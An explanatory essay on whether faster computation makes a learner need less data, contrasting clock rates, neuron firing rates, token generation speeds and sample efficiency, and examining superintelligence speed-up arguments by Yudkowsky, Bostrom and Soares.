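# Does faster computation make a learner need less data?

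## What do speed and sample efficiency each measure?

A machine learning program improves at a task by adjusting itself to data. How quickly it learns depends on its speed and its sample efficiency. Speed is how much computing it does per second, and sample efficiency is how little data it needs to reach a given standard. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, yet AI systems usually train on far more data than a person ever encounters. This is possible because sample efficiency doesn't measure time, so high speed doesn't imply high sample efficiency, or the reverse.

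### Ticks, spikes and training steps

A processor's clock rate is the number of times its timing signal ticks per second, measured in hertz. A 3.2-gigahertz chip ticks 3.2 billion times a second, and the chipmaker Intel explains that billions of transistors (tiny electrical switches) open and close during each tick. A processor sometimes finishes several instructions in one tick and sometimes needs several ticks for one instruction, so a newer chip can be faster than an older one with a higher clock rate. Intel advises comparing clock rates only within the same brand and generation.

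Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, have no common clock of this sort. Each neuron combines inputs from many others and either emits a spike, a brief electrical pulse, or stays silent. The signal passes to the next cell across a junction called a synapse. *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces* (Rana, Babushkina and colleagues, 2025) treats synapses as the brain's most basic computational units. Brains learn largely through changes in the strength of their synapses.

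A spike lasts about 2 milliseconds, according to *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013). The paper also gives figures for firing rate, the number of spikes a neuron emits per second. Some researchers assume an average of 5 hertz, but certain neurons reach 500 or more, and the granule cells of the cerebellum, which make up half the neurons in the brain, fire at about 0.5. Firing rates therefore span a factor of a thousand, so no single figure describes all neurons.

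An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units and the adjustable numbers, or parameters, that connect them. People often loosely compare a parameter to a synapse. The network learns in training steps, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* divides into two passes. In the forward pass, the network makes predictions for a small batch of examples and calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong they were. In the backward pass, it adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss. With 1,000 examples in batches of 50, the network takes 20 steps to go through the whole set once, which is called an epoch. For a large network, a single step takes a great many clock ticks on many chips at once. Counting a chip's ticks or a brain's spikes doesn't measure how much either has learned.

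### Two kinds of speed

Latency is the time one complete step takes when the next step has to wait for its result. Throughput is the total work done per second, including work done in parallel. A system can have both high throughput and high latency.

Language models are a good example because they write one token at a time (a token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word), and each token depends on the ones before it. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, chart the trade-off on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. When many users' requests were batched together, each chip produced about 5,900 tokens a second, but each user received only about 25, or one every 40 milliseconds. At the other end of the chart, each user received about 260 a second, roughly ten times as many, while output per chip fell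 about thirtyfold, to 200. (The per-chip figure can be lower than the per-user figure because several chips share the work for each user.) Shan and colleagues compare the high-output setting to a bus and the fast one to a race car. MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*, an industry benchmark, also plots throughput and per-user speed on separate axes. Brains are more like the bus, because sensory signals take 10 to 15 milliseconds to clear each stage of processing, according to *Neural synchrony in cortical networks*, but billions of neurons work in parallel.

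Adding chips usually increases throughput, but latency is harder to improve. Shan and colleagues point out that the rate at which a GPU can move data in and out of memory grows two- or threefold with each generation, while the delay before the data starts to arrive has not improved at all. That delay slows training because the steps run in sequence. Step 501 starts from the parameters that step 500 produced, so a thousand chips can share the work within a step but cannot do all the steps at the same time.

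Total training computation is the number of FLOPs (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) that a whole training run takes. A given run takes the same number of FLOPs on a fast machine as on a slow one. Dividing that number by the throughput, which is the rate at which the machine performs FLOPs, gives the running time.

### Counting samples

A sample is one piece of experience that a learner gets from outside itself, such as a word of text, a labelled picture or a step in a game. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, turns the everyday idea into a formula:

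sample efficiency = 1 ÷ (samples the learner needs to reach a given score on a given task)

Dorner measures sample efficiency by fixing a score and counting the samples needed to reach it. This is easier to interpret than comparing scores after a fixed number of samples, because needing double the samples for the same score means half the efficiency, while it is unclear whether double the score in a video game means playing twice as well. The score should come from cases that differ from the ones in training, since a learner that had only memorised its examples would otherwise look excellent. Doing well on new cases is called generalisation. Learning theory has a related term, sample complexity, for the number of samples that a proof shows to be necessary or sufficient for a given accuracy.

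Dorner's history of programs that learn Atari video games shows that a newer program can train in much less time than an older one while using far more data. In 2015 the program DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, which took 9.5 days. In 2019 its successor MuZero trained on 20 billion frames in 12 hours, a hundred times as many frames in about a nineteenth of the time. At the games' normal 60 frames a second, 20 billion frames would take more than ten years of continuous play.

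Dorner also reports a MuZero result after only 200 million frames, DQN's whole budget. By then MuZero's median score was 731% on a scale that sets human play at 100%, and it had passed DQN's score long before that. Its longer training run therefore doesn't mean that it was a hundred times less sample-efficient. Researchers may continue a run long after the learner reaches the score in question.

### What "few examples" leaves out

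The common remark that people learn from few examples means little until somebody adds which task, how well, and starting from where.

A learner's sample efficiency can differ greatly between tasks that look alike. An essay on LessWrong cites the game-playing program EfficientZero V2. After about two hours of play per game, it beats the human benchmark on average across a set of Atari games, but it still does badly on some where rewards are rare and the player has to explore for a long time.

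The target success rate matters just as much. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compared several control programs for a cheap robot arm. One had been pretrained, meaning it had first gone through general training on a large body of data. After 12 human demonstrations, it reached the ball in 27 of 40 attempts, while the program ACT, given the same 12, reached it in 6 of 60. From 100 demonstrations on, a program with no pretraining was at least as successful as the pretrained one. The pretrained program was therefore much more sample-efficient at reaching a modest success rate, but had no advantage at reaching a high one.

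*DARWIN* (2026) isolates the effect of the starting point, because the same network learned the same task from two starting points. The task was to estimate the chlorophyll in seawater. Starting from random parameters and using the full training set of about 870,000 samples, the network reached an average error of 0.070 milligrams per cubic metre. After pretraining, it reached 0.066 with a tenth of those samples. The pretraining also used data, so a claim about sample efficiency has to specify whether that data counts.

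Comparisons with people usually ignore what the learner already knows. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours while self-driving systems train on billions of miles, but the teenager has already spent well over a decade seeing, moving and watching traffic. The LessWrong essay likens the driving lessons to fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts an already trained network. Byrnes agrees that the bare comparison is unfair but denies that a fair one would close the gap. He argues that no known algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive from 30 hours of practice. The essay's author gave about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with around two years of varied driving experience, could match a human driver. Stating the starting point leaves a disagreement about what algorithms can do, which somebody could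 test.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a stated range of tasks, and requires any measure of it to control for experience and priors. A prior is anything a learner assumes or favours before it sees the samples. On this view, a fair comparison needs two systems with similar priors and practice, and the more intelligent one is whichever ends up with more skill.

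Marginal sample efficiency is how few samples a trained learner needs to learn one more skill. It can be good even in a learner that needed a great deal of data to train from scratch. Whether it is good in today's language models is disputed. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that it is not. Even after pretraining, he says, a model needs worked examples and marking schemes from hundreds of human experts for each professional skill, whereas an educated person does not need a hundred professors to pick up a new programming language. The LessWrong essay observes that a leading model will often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example. Both can be right, because they concern different tasks and different standards of performance. The essay is about using a notation correctly within one session through in-context learning, in which the model picks up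 a pattern from its input with no change to its parameters. Patel is talking about dependable professional work, which models learn through further training.

### Experience from the world and experience from inside

Some learners generate much of their own experience. The program AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) notes that it therefore has no shortage of data, while a robot has to gather its data by acting in the real world. Other programs learn a world model, a simulator that predicts what the environment will do next, and practise inside it. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that these programs often need fewer samples from the environment if the model's predictions are good.

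The question "how many games did it need?" may have two answers. Byrnes imagines someone objecting that AlphaZero needed only 100 of its 40 million games of self-play to learn the rules, and that the rest might as well have been "in its head". He replies that the 40 million still matters to anyone who wants to understand the system. That seems right for a comparison with human learning. But an estimate of how long learning takes should count the two kinds of experience separately, because a learner has to wait for experience from the world, while the time it takes to generate experience internally depends on computation.

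Samples also differ in how much they teach. A model that learns by predicting text gets a correction at every token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a model gains less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens it generates when it trains on long reasoning problems and the only feedback is whether its final answer was right. A combined count of the two kinds of token would therefore mean very little.

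### How long learning takes

Speed and sample efficiency meet in the calendar. A rough estimate of the time a learner needs is

calendar time ≈ the larger of data time and computing time

data time = samples needed × seconds per sample ÷ parallel streams

computing time = total computation ÷ throughput

The larger of the two times determines the total because a learner can usually compute while it waits for the next samples. If it had to alternate between computing and collecting samples, the total would be the sum of the two times. That is at most double the larger one, so the estimate would be too low by at most a factor of two. The estimate also ignores latency, so a run made of very many short steps may take longer than its computing time suggests.

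A faster processor shortens computing time directly. It shortens the time spent collecting data only if it lets the learner learn from fewer samples, perhaps by doing more work on each one, or if it makes the samples arrive sooner, as when a simulator generates them.

Suppose two learners learn the same skill from scratch to the same standard. The numbers are invented and round. The fast learner needs 1,000,000 samples and the sample-efficient learner needs 1,000. Each uses 10^18 FLOPs in total, so the sample-efficient learner does 1,000 times as much computation per sample. The fast learner runs at 10^15 FLOPs a second and finishes its computing in 17 minutes. The sample-efficient learner runs at a hundredth of that rate and takes 28 hours.

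| Where the samples come from | Fast, data-hungry learner | Slow, data-thrifty learner |
|---|---|---|
| One machine, 10 seconds per sample | 116 days | 28 hours |
| 1,000 such machines in parallel | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| One simulator, a thousandth of a second per sample | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| One machine, 10 seconds per sample, both processors ten times faster | 116 days | 2.8 hours |

With one machine, the fast learner spends nearly all of its 116 days waiting for samples, so a processor ten times faster saves it almost no time. The same upgrade speeds up the thrifty learner considerably, until it too has to wait for samples. Using parallel machines or a simulator reverses which learner finishes first, although neither learner's sample efficiency has changed.

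When a model learns from existing text, computing time dominates because a computer can read the text in bulk. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026) lists a model called Inkling that trained on 45 trillion tokens in roughly 100 to 120 days, or four to five million tokens a second. In some physical systems, waiting for data can take far longer than computing. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes systems in which a single step of control lasts anywhere from an hour to several months. A learner that needed 100 one-month steps from one such system would wait more than eight years, however fast its chip was.

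## Why are clock rates compared with neuron firing rates?

People who compare clock rates with firing rates usually want to estimate how fast a machine could think. The comparison comes from books and essays about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Because transistors switch much faster than neurons fire, the authors infer that a mind made of transistors could run much faster than a brain. A claim about learning requires a further premise, which the best-known authors don't assert.

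### From brain physics to clock rates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an early version of this argument in his 2008 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He started from the physics of the brain, not from any particular chip. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation at a synapse uses over a million times the minimum energy that physics requires. He concludes that a brain could physically run a million times faster than ours without being smaller or colder. At that speed, a human mind would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds.

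In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares neurons' peak firing rate of about 200 hertz with a microprocessor's clock rate of about 2 gigahertz, which is ten million times faster. In the extract reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he mainly infers that the brain can't complete much more than a hundred sequential steps in under a second, so it has to do a great many things at once. Many important algorithms can't be split up that way, and he expects that adding some fast sequential processing would improve performance on many mental tasks.

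Bostrom (1998) had earlier used firing rates to estimate the whole brain's throughput. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and arrived at about 10^17 operations a second. Unlike that estimate, the 2014 ratio doesn't depend on how many neurons the brain has.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took the argument to a wide readership in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They allowed for the possibility that one spike does the work of many switches:

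1,000,000,000 switches per second ÷ 100 spikes per second = 10,000,000

10,000,000 ÷ 1,000 switches per spike = 10,000

On this reckoning, existing hardware could support human-quality thinking at 10,000 times human speed.

The result depends heavily on which neuron firing rate is used. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that even the fastest neurons fire only a hundred times a second. That is too low, since some reach 500 or more. Using 500 would cut the result to 2,000. The average neuron fires much more slowly. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* gives a best guess of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which would raise the result to between 500,000 and 10 million.

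But a neuron that fires once a second can respond in much less than a second. The speed of thought depends on latency, and sensory signals take 10 to 15 milliseconds per stage, or 67 to 100 stages a second. So 100 is a reasonable figure to use, though for a different reason from the one in the supplement.

The estimated speed-up also depends on what counts as a step. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a LessWrong essay, allows the same 1,000 or so clock cycles for a whole thought and gets a millionfold speed-up. At a billion cycles a second, that implies that a brain has about one thought a second.

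### The premises

Written out in full, the route from transistors to learning has four premises:

1. Transistors switch faster than neurons spike.
2. A limited number of switches, one after another, can do the work of a spike.
3. A mind made of faster elements can think faster.
4. A mind that thinks faster is a better learner, in that it needs fewer samples.

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Soares all accept that electronics is faster than neurons and that a mind could use the difference to think faster. Only the 2025 book gives a figure for how much computation a spike does. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that nobody knew how much of a neuron's detail a simulation would have to keep, though he was willing to bet that simple, standardised units would be enough.

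None of them argues that a learner with a higher clock rate needs fewer samples. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky doubted that a thousand times the hardware would produce a thousand times the intelligence, though he added that doubt alone is a poor guide when nobody can do the calculation. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and he took this as a hint that software matters more than hardware.

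### What is a spike worth?

The weakest number in the 2025 arithmetic is the allowance of 1,000 switches per spike. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a pulse whose strength changes along its route, so that a circuit has to update its record of the pulse 1,000 times, with each update depending on the last. They consider this allowance generous, but it covers only the information that a spike carries. They explicitly exclude the computation that determines whether the neuron spikes, and they say the number isn't a prediction of how many transistor operations a full simulation of a neuron would take.

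That is a large omission, because a spike results from combining thousands of inputs. Critics of the book raised this in an online exchange in 2025. One pointed out that a single FLOP takes a great many transistor switches, and even a low estimate of one FLOP per synapse gives about 1,000 FLOPs per spike. This critic thought a spike was probably equivalent to well over 1,000 transistor operations and wouldn't rule out billions.

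Defenders replied that the 1,000 is the number of switches in a row, regardless of how many transistors work in parallel. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 5,000 logic gates of four transistors each, or about 20,000 transistors, yet a multiplication can take only around eight clock cycles. The machine would be slower than a brain if billions of operations per spike had to happen in sequence, but it would only have to be bigger if they could happen in parallel.

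Most of the work of adding up a neuron's inputs can be done in parallel. Bostrom's 1998 estimate uses 5,000 synapses per neuron. Adding 5,000 numbers one at a time takes 4,999 steps. A circuit that adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, needs only 13 rounds, because each round halves the count. At eight cycles a round, this takes 104 cycles. The circuit still performs 4,999 additions and needs 2,500 adders for the first round alone, so the inputs add far more to the hardware than to the delay.

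Whether a neuron fires can depend on when its inputs arrive, and Bostrom thought a simulation with steps of about a millisecond would usually capture this. At 100 spikes a second, there are ten such steps per spike. Ten rounds of addition at 104 cycles each take 1,040 cycles, which is almost exactly the book's allowance. This is a rough estimate for a very simple neuron, and it assumes that every number is already available to the circuit.

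Real neurons may do more, and some of that work may have to happen in order. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists don't agree on a figure for this, but they would be surprised if the shortest possible sequence took well over 1,000 switches. Even a million switches in a row would leave the machine ten times faster than the brain, and the advantage would vanish only at ten million. The defenders therefore have the better case on the narrow question of minimum delay.

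People can easily lose sight of that distinction when they work from actual chips. One participant in the exchange modelled 7,000 interconnected neurons as the multiplication of two 7,000-by-7,000 tables of numbers, which takes about 700 billion FLOPs. An H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, would need a millisecond, or a million clock cycles, to do this. But updating the neurons once means multiplying one such table by a list of 7,000 values, which takes about 98 million FLOPs, a seven-thousandth as many. Even the uncorrected estimate of a millisecond is a tenth of the 10 milliseconds between spikes at 100 hertz. That millisecond is the time one chip would take to do all the work, which a larger machine could divide among many chips.

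The critics have a stronger case about how much hardware high speeds require. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, another LessWrong essay, argues that discussions of AI capabilities should focus on total computation instead of clock rates. A commenter there estimated that dedicated chips could run a language model one to two million times faster than the brain, assuming the brain runs at 1 to 2 kilohertz. This would take about 2,400 times as much hardware as the 128 chips then rumoured to run one copy of GPT-4. Nobody knows how much hardware a machine with the brain's abilities would need. A report on brain computation from the funder Coefficient Giving concludes that 10^15 FLOPs a second is more likely than not to be enough, but gives a chance of up to 10% that the task needs more than 10^21, a million times as much.

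A count of switches per spike also leaves out time that a machine needs for learning. The simplest device in the supplement represents each neuron as either firing or silent, with permanent wiring that determines which neurons fire next. It would run at transistor speed, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it couldn't learn, because its rules could never change. A machine that learns has to store its connection strengths somewhere it can change them, and reading and rewriting them takes time.

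### Faster and better

Even if a machine needed little computation to replace each spike, faster components would not guarantee quicker answers. The machine might need more steps than a brain to reach the same conclusion, or use its extra speed to think for longer. The argument that faster components mean faster thought is most convincing for a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical software copy of a particular person's brain. An emulation would follow the same steps as the original, so running it faster would make every thought take less time.

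Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but faster, from quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that is beyond humans in practice. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, compares them to two bakers, one who bakes a cake faster and one who bakes a better cake. The writer Vernor Vinge had drawn a similar distinction in 1993, and Yudkowsky quotes him in the 2008 chapter. Vinge called a human-like mind running at high speed "weak" superhumanity. To show what it lacks, he asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight.

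*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints a passage in which Bostrom imagines an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain. It reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. It has the knowledge and learning ability of the person it copies, so if that person needs three worked examples to grasp a method, the emulation does too, though it gets through them sooner.

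Bostrom's emulation also watches a teacup fall to the carpet over what feels like several hours, though a one-metre drop would feel like about an hour and a quarter. It has far longer to think about the fall than a human onlooker, but it has still seen only one cup drop. Its clock rate doesn't determine how much more it could learn from that fall, because that depends on what can be inferred from the evidence.

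The arithmetic makes no allowance for any of this. In general form it is

speed-up = switches per second ÷ (spikes per second × switches in a row per spike)

The comparison between clock rates and neuron firing rates doesn't include the number of samples, so two programs on identical chips get the same speed-up even if one needs a thousand times as many samples as the other.

In his list of machine advantages, Bostrom treats data separately from speed. He suggests that a machine could take in more data by adding millions of sensors, and that a billion copies of a program could pool what each had learned in the past hour. A slow machine could have these important advantages too.

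Some people who defend the speed comparison also think machines learn poorly from data. In the 2025 exchange, the participant who opened by defending the book's arithmetic believed humans were "wildly more data efficient" than AI, and suggested that the speed of learning might matter more than the speed of processing. When asked for evidence, the participant admitted having no good source and said it would not be very surprising if large models were just as efficient. The 10,000-fold figure is compatible with both views about data.

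Speed could still improve sample efficiency indirectly. Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so a very fast mind might use its extra thinking time to invent a learning method that needs less data. How long that took would depend partly on how many experiments it required and how quickly they produced results.

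## How fast do brains and AI systems run when the same thing is measured?

A computer chip is millions of times faster than a neuron when measured by clock rate. A leading AI model writes about 20 times faster than a quick typist, or nearly 300 times faster on specialised hardware. A single AI chip does roughly as much computation per second as a human brain, although estimates for the brain are very uncertain. These comparisons are compatible because writing speed depends on latency, total computation depends on throughput, and clock rate alone determines neither.

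### From ticks to tokens

In January 2024 the researcher Ege Erdil calculated how long a language model takes to produce one token. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* uses figures for Nvidia's A100, a GPU whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Reading from the chip's closest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next closest 200 to 350. Because of these waits and the time needed to start each job, even a tiny matrix multiplication (the operation on tables of numbers that makes up most of a model's work) takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. A multiplication large enough to use the whole chip takes about 100 microseconds.

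A language model has to do many of these multiplications in order. Erdil assumes about 100 layers, which are stages that the data passes through one after another, with at least two multiplications in each:

100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

1 second ÷ 20 milliseconds = 50 tokens per second

The chip's clock therefore ticks about 28 million times for every token. The chip can work on many users' requests during those 20 milliseconds, but no single reply can grow faster than 50 tokens a second. That is about 37 words a second, roughly nine times as fast as most adults read, which is about four words a second. Erdil describes the rate as not far from human reading speed, which understates the difference.

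The 100 microseconds is an economic limit more than a physical one. Companies want their expensive chips kept busy, and small multiplications leave most of a chip idle. If every multiplication took the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, 200 of them would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model could write about 1,100 tokens a second. A large model's multiplications are too big for one A100 to do that quickly, but other hardware can come closer to that speed.

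### Token rates in 2026

Erdil's figure still describes ordinary service well. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), a new service runs the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies about 54 tokens a second for standard service. The median provider's speed was similar for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Cerebras ran it at 981 tokens a second, 23 times the median provider's speed, which puts the median at about 43 tokens a second.

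Cerebras also supplies the hardware for OpenAI's fast service. A GPU keeps a model's parameters in separate memory chips and has to move them to the processor repeatedly. Cerebras (2026) explains that this movement limits the speed of large models more than the arithmetic does. Adding GPUs doesn't necessarily help, because they have to wait for one another at the end of each layer, and past a certain number the extra waiting outweighs the time saved. Cerebras instead makes one processor from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips, and puts 44 gigabytes of memory right beside its 900,000 cores. GPT-5.6 Sol needs several wafers, each holding some of its layers, so only intermediate results have to move between them.

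Ordinary GPUs can also run models much faster than 50 tokens a second. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second on a standard machine with eight GPUs, about ten times its usual speed, at three times the price. Xiaomi stored most of the model's parameters in only 4 bits each, so there was less data to move. It also used speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once.

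Erdil's calculation relies on a link between tokens and sequential steps that doesn't hold under speculative decoding, where the large model can accept several tokens in one pass. If it accepts five tokens per pass, it needs only 200 passes to write 1,000 tokens. A rise in the token rate therefore overstates how much faster the large model itself is running.

These rates are still rising. In November 2026, a single session with the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 848 tokens a second on a rack of Nvidia chips, up from 596 on the same rack about a month earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026). Cerebras (2026) extrapolates from its own tests that its newest system, the CS-4, would run models with over 10 trillion parameters at more than 1,000 tokens a second. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) gives a 2027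 target of up to 5,000 tokens a second for the largest models.

### How far could dedicated hardware go?

Some of Erdil's readers replied that his calculation describes GPUs and not the limits of electronics. An engineer who works on AI chips imagined a machine with a separate multiplier for every connection in the network, much as a brain has a separate synapse for each connection. The engineer estimated that an H100 has about 560,000 multipliers, which it reuses, and that a machine for a model with 175 billion connections would need 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. The estimate of a speed one to two million times the brain's assumes this design.

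Erdil objected that such a machine might be too big to run at that speed. With 10^15 multipliers, a few times the number of synapses in a brain, it would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes around 3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a single clock for the whole machine could tick only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer answered that the machine could consist of some 10,000 chips, each with its own clock. Groups of chips would each handle one layer and pass the results on through optical links. Erdil pointed out that time spent in those links would still add to the delay for each token.

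Both points are correct, and the delay depends on the layout. If neighbouring layers sat next to each other and the signal travelled 3 kilometres in total, the trip would take 10 microseconds. If distance were the only limit, the machine could produce up to 100,000 tokens a second, nearly 2,000 times the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol's standard service. The engineer thought nobody would build such a machine for now, because slower systems that share their hardware get more value from the same silicon and electricity.

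In February 2026, a company called Taalas announced a chip with a single language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wired permanently into the silicon. Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip generates 17,000 tokens a second for each user, or one every 59 microseconds. The model has only 8 billion parameters, and Taalas compressed them so heavily that the answers got somewhat worse. Still, the chip costs less to build and uses less power than its competitors, so dedicated hardware for a small model need not be extravagant.

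The chip loses most of its ability to learn, like the permanently wired device that Yudkowsky and Soares imagined. Its users can fine-tune it only through small sets of extra parameters, and putting a new model into silicon takes about two months.

### Speed and the quality of the answer

Erdil argued that a token rate means little without considering the quality of the tokens, since a program that prints random words can be extremely fast. A model with fewer layers finishes each token sooner but usually gives worse answers. GPT-3.5 was faster per token than its successor GPT-4, but he considered GPT-4 the faster thinker on any difficult problem.

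Rankings of commercial models show the same pattern. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, which predates GPT-6, lists Mercury 2 as the fastest, at 939 tokens a second. None of the four fastest models was among the four most capable. But better hardware can weaken this trade-off between speed and capability. Cerebras, for example, says its version of GPT-5.6 Sol has the same parameters, numerical precision and reasoning settings as the standard one.

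A commenter replying to Erdil suggested comparing how long a person and a model take on tasks that both can do, and estimated that the language models of the time ran at 10 to 100 times human speed. Erdil accepted that AI could think faster than people, but not ten million times faster, and warned that the same reasoning would make a calculator a faster thinker than GPT-4. He also pointed out that in 1997, chess programs on home computers could match the best human players only if they had far more time.

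Timing whole tasks seems fairer than comparing token rates, because a model can produce useless text quickly. Models also differ in how many tokens they use per task. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same overall score on its tests, but Astra used 27,000 tokens per task and Fable 78,000. At equal token rates, Astra would finish writing in about a third of the time.

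Generating tokens faster doesn't shorten a task by the same factor, either. Cerebras found that the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed a sample of legal, financial and engineering tasks 5.6 times faster than the standard version, even though it generates tokens up to 14 times faster. If the full fourteenfold speed-up applied, about 12% of the standard version's time must have gone to something other than generating tokens, such as waiting for other software. In that case, even generating tokens instantly would make the tasks less than nine times faster.

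### How fast is a brain?

An average neuron fires at most about twice a second, but a brain doesn't have to wait for each neuron's next spike, because other neurons fire in the meantime. If 100 billion neurons each fire once a second on average, about 10 billion fire in any tenth of a second.

Signals also take time to travel. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 150 metres a second, so a metre takes nearly 7 milliseconds. Light covers a metre in about 3 billionths of a second, so optical links are about two million times faster. In the discussion of Erdil's essay, the chip engineer broke down a 300-millisecond human reaction. The signal takes about 3.5 milliseconds to pass along the optic nerve, at an assumed 13 metres a second, and about 100 milliseconds to reach a limb. That leaves a little under 200 milliseconds for the brain. If each stage of processing takes 10 to 15 milliseconds,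 the brain can complete only 13 to 20 stages in a row.

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard's *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982) gives an earlier version of Bostrom's limit of about a hundred sequential steps. A neuron needs a few milliseconds for each basic operation, and people can recognise a face or understand a word in a few hundred milliseconds, which leaves time for only about 100 steps. This "100-step" limit applies to quick perception, and someone who spends an hour on a problem can take far more steps.

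The limit allows a rough comparison of sequential steps. If each step takes 5 milliseconds, a brain completes 200 steps a second. A language model that does 200 sequential multiplications per token and writes 50 tokens a second completes 10,000 steps a second, or 50 times as many. One multiplication is only loosely equivalent to one step in the brain, but both combine many inputs at once and pass on the results.

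People's actions are slower still. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister estimate that about 10^9 bits a second reach the senses, a hundred million times as much.

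By the same method, a model writing 54 tokens a second produces about 40 words, or 200 bits, a second, which is 20 times the typist's rate. At 750 tokens a second, the ratio is about 280. The comparison covers only written output, so it doesn't count the small corrections that keep the typist's balance and guide each finger, and it can't measure how much thinking came before the writing in either case.

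### How much computing does a brain do?

A brain's total computation is harder to estimate than its output, because nobody knows how much of what neurons do matters for thinking. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* avoids part of the problem by counting messages instead of calculations. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, a measure of how many links in a network a computer can follow each second. In a brain, the links are synapses:

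1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The estimate spans a factor of about 36, almost entirely because firing rates are uncertain. It also leaves out any communication inside a neuron and assumes that neurons with many synapses fire about as often as neurons with few. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, compared the estimate with the best supercomputer's score on this test, 2.3 × 10^13, and found that the brain was somewhere between equally fast and 30 times as fast.

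Converting messages into FLOPs requires another assumption. In the Coefficient Giving report, Joseph Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike that reaches a synapse. With 10^13 to 10^15 such events a second, the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs a second. Carlsmith considers 10^15, the middle of this range, probably sufficient.

Erdil also uses 10^15 operations per second for the brain, which is about what one H100 can do. The brain runs on 20 watts and the chip on 700. One reply questioned whether the two numbers measure the same thing. A chip's rating counts the arithmetic it performs, while the brain's figure is an estimate of the arithmetic a computer would need to imitate the brain's internal workings. A different program might produce equally good answers with much less arithmetic. If so, the estimates overstate the brain's power for the purpose of predicting how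 much computation AI needs.

The estimates also imply that a brain does far more computing per word than a language model. Erdil estimated that generating a token in 2024 took 10^11 to 10^12 FLOPs, so a machine with the brain's 10^15 FLOPs a second could write 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. A typist produces two words a second, which works out to 5 × 10^14 FLOPs per word, roughly 400 to 4,000 times as much as the model uses. Much of the brain's computation goes to seeing, moving and other things it does at the same time, and nobody knows how much goes into choosing the words.

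A bigger chip can do much more than an H100. The three wafer-sized chips in the CS-4 do 7.5 × 10^17 FLOPs a second in total, or 2.5 × 10^17 each, according to Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference*. A hypothetical data centre with 100,000 H100s could in principle do 10^20 FLOPs a second and would use 70 megawatts for the chips alone. That might be enough to run a great many minds at once, but it wouldn't make any one of them 100,000 times faster.

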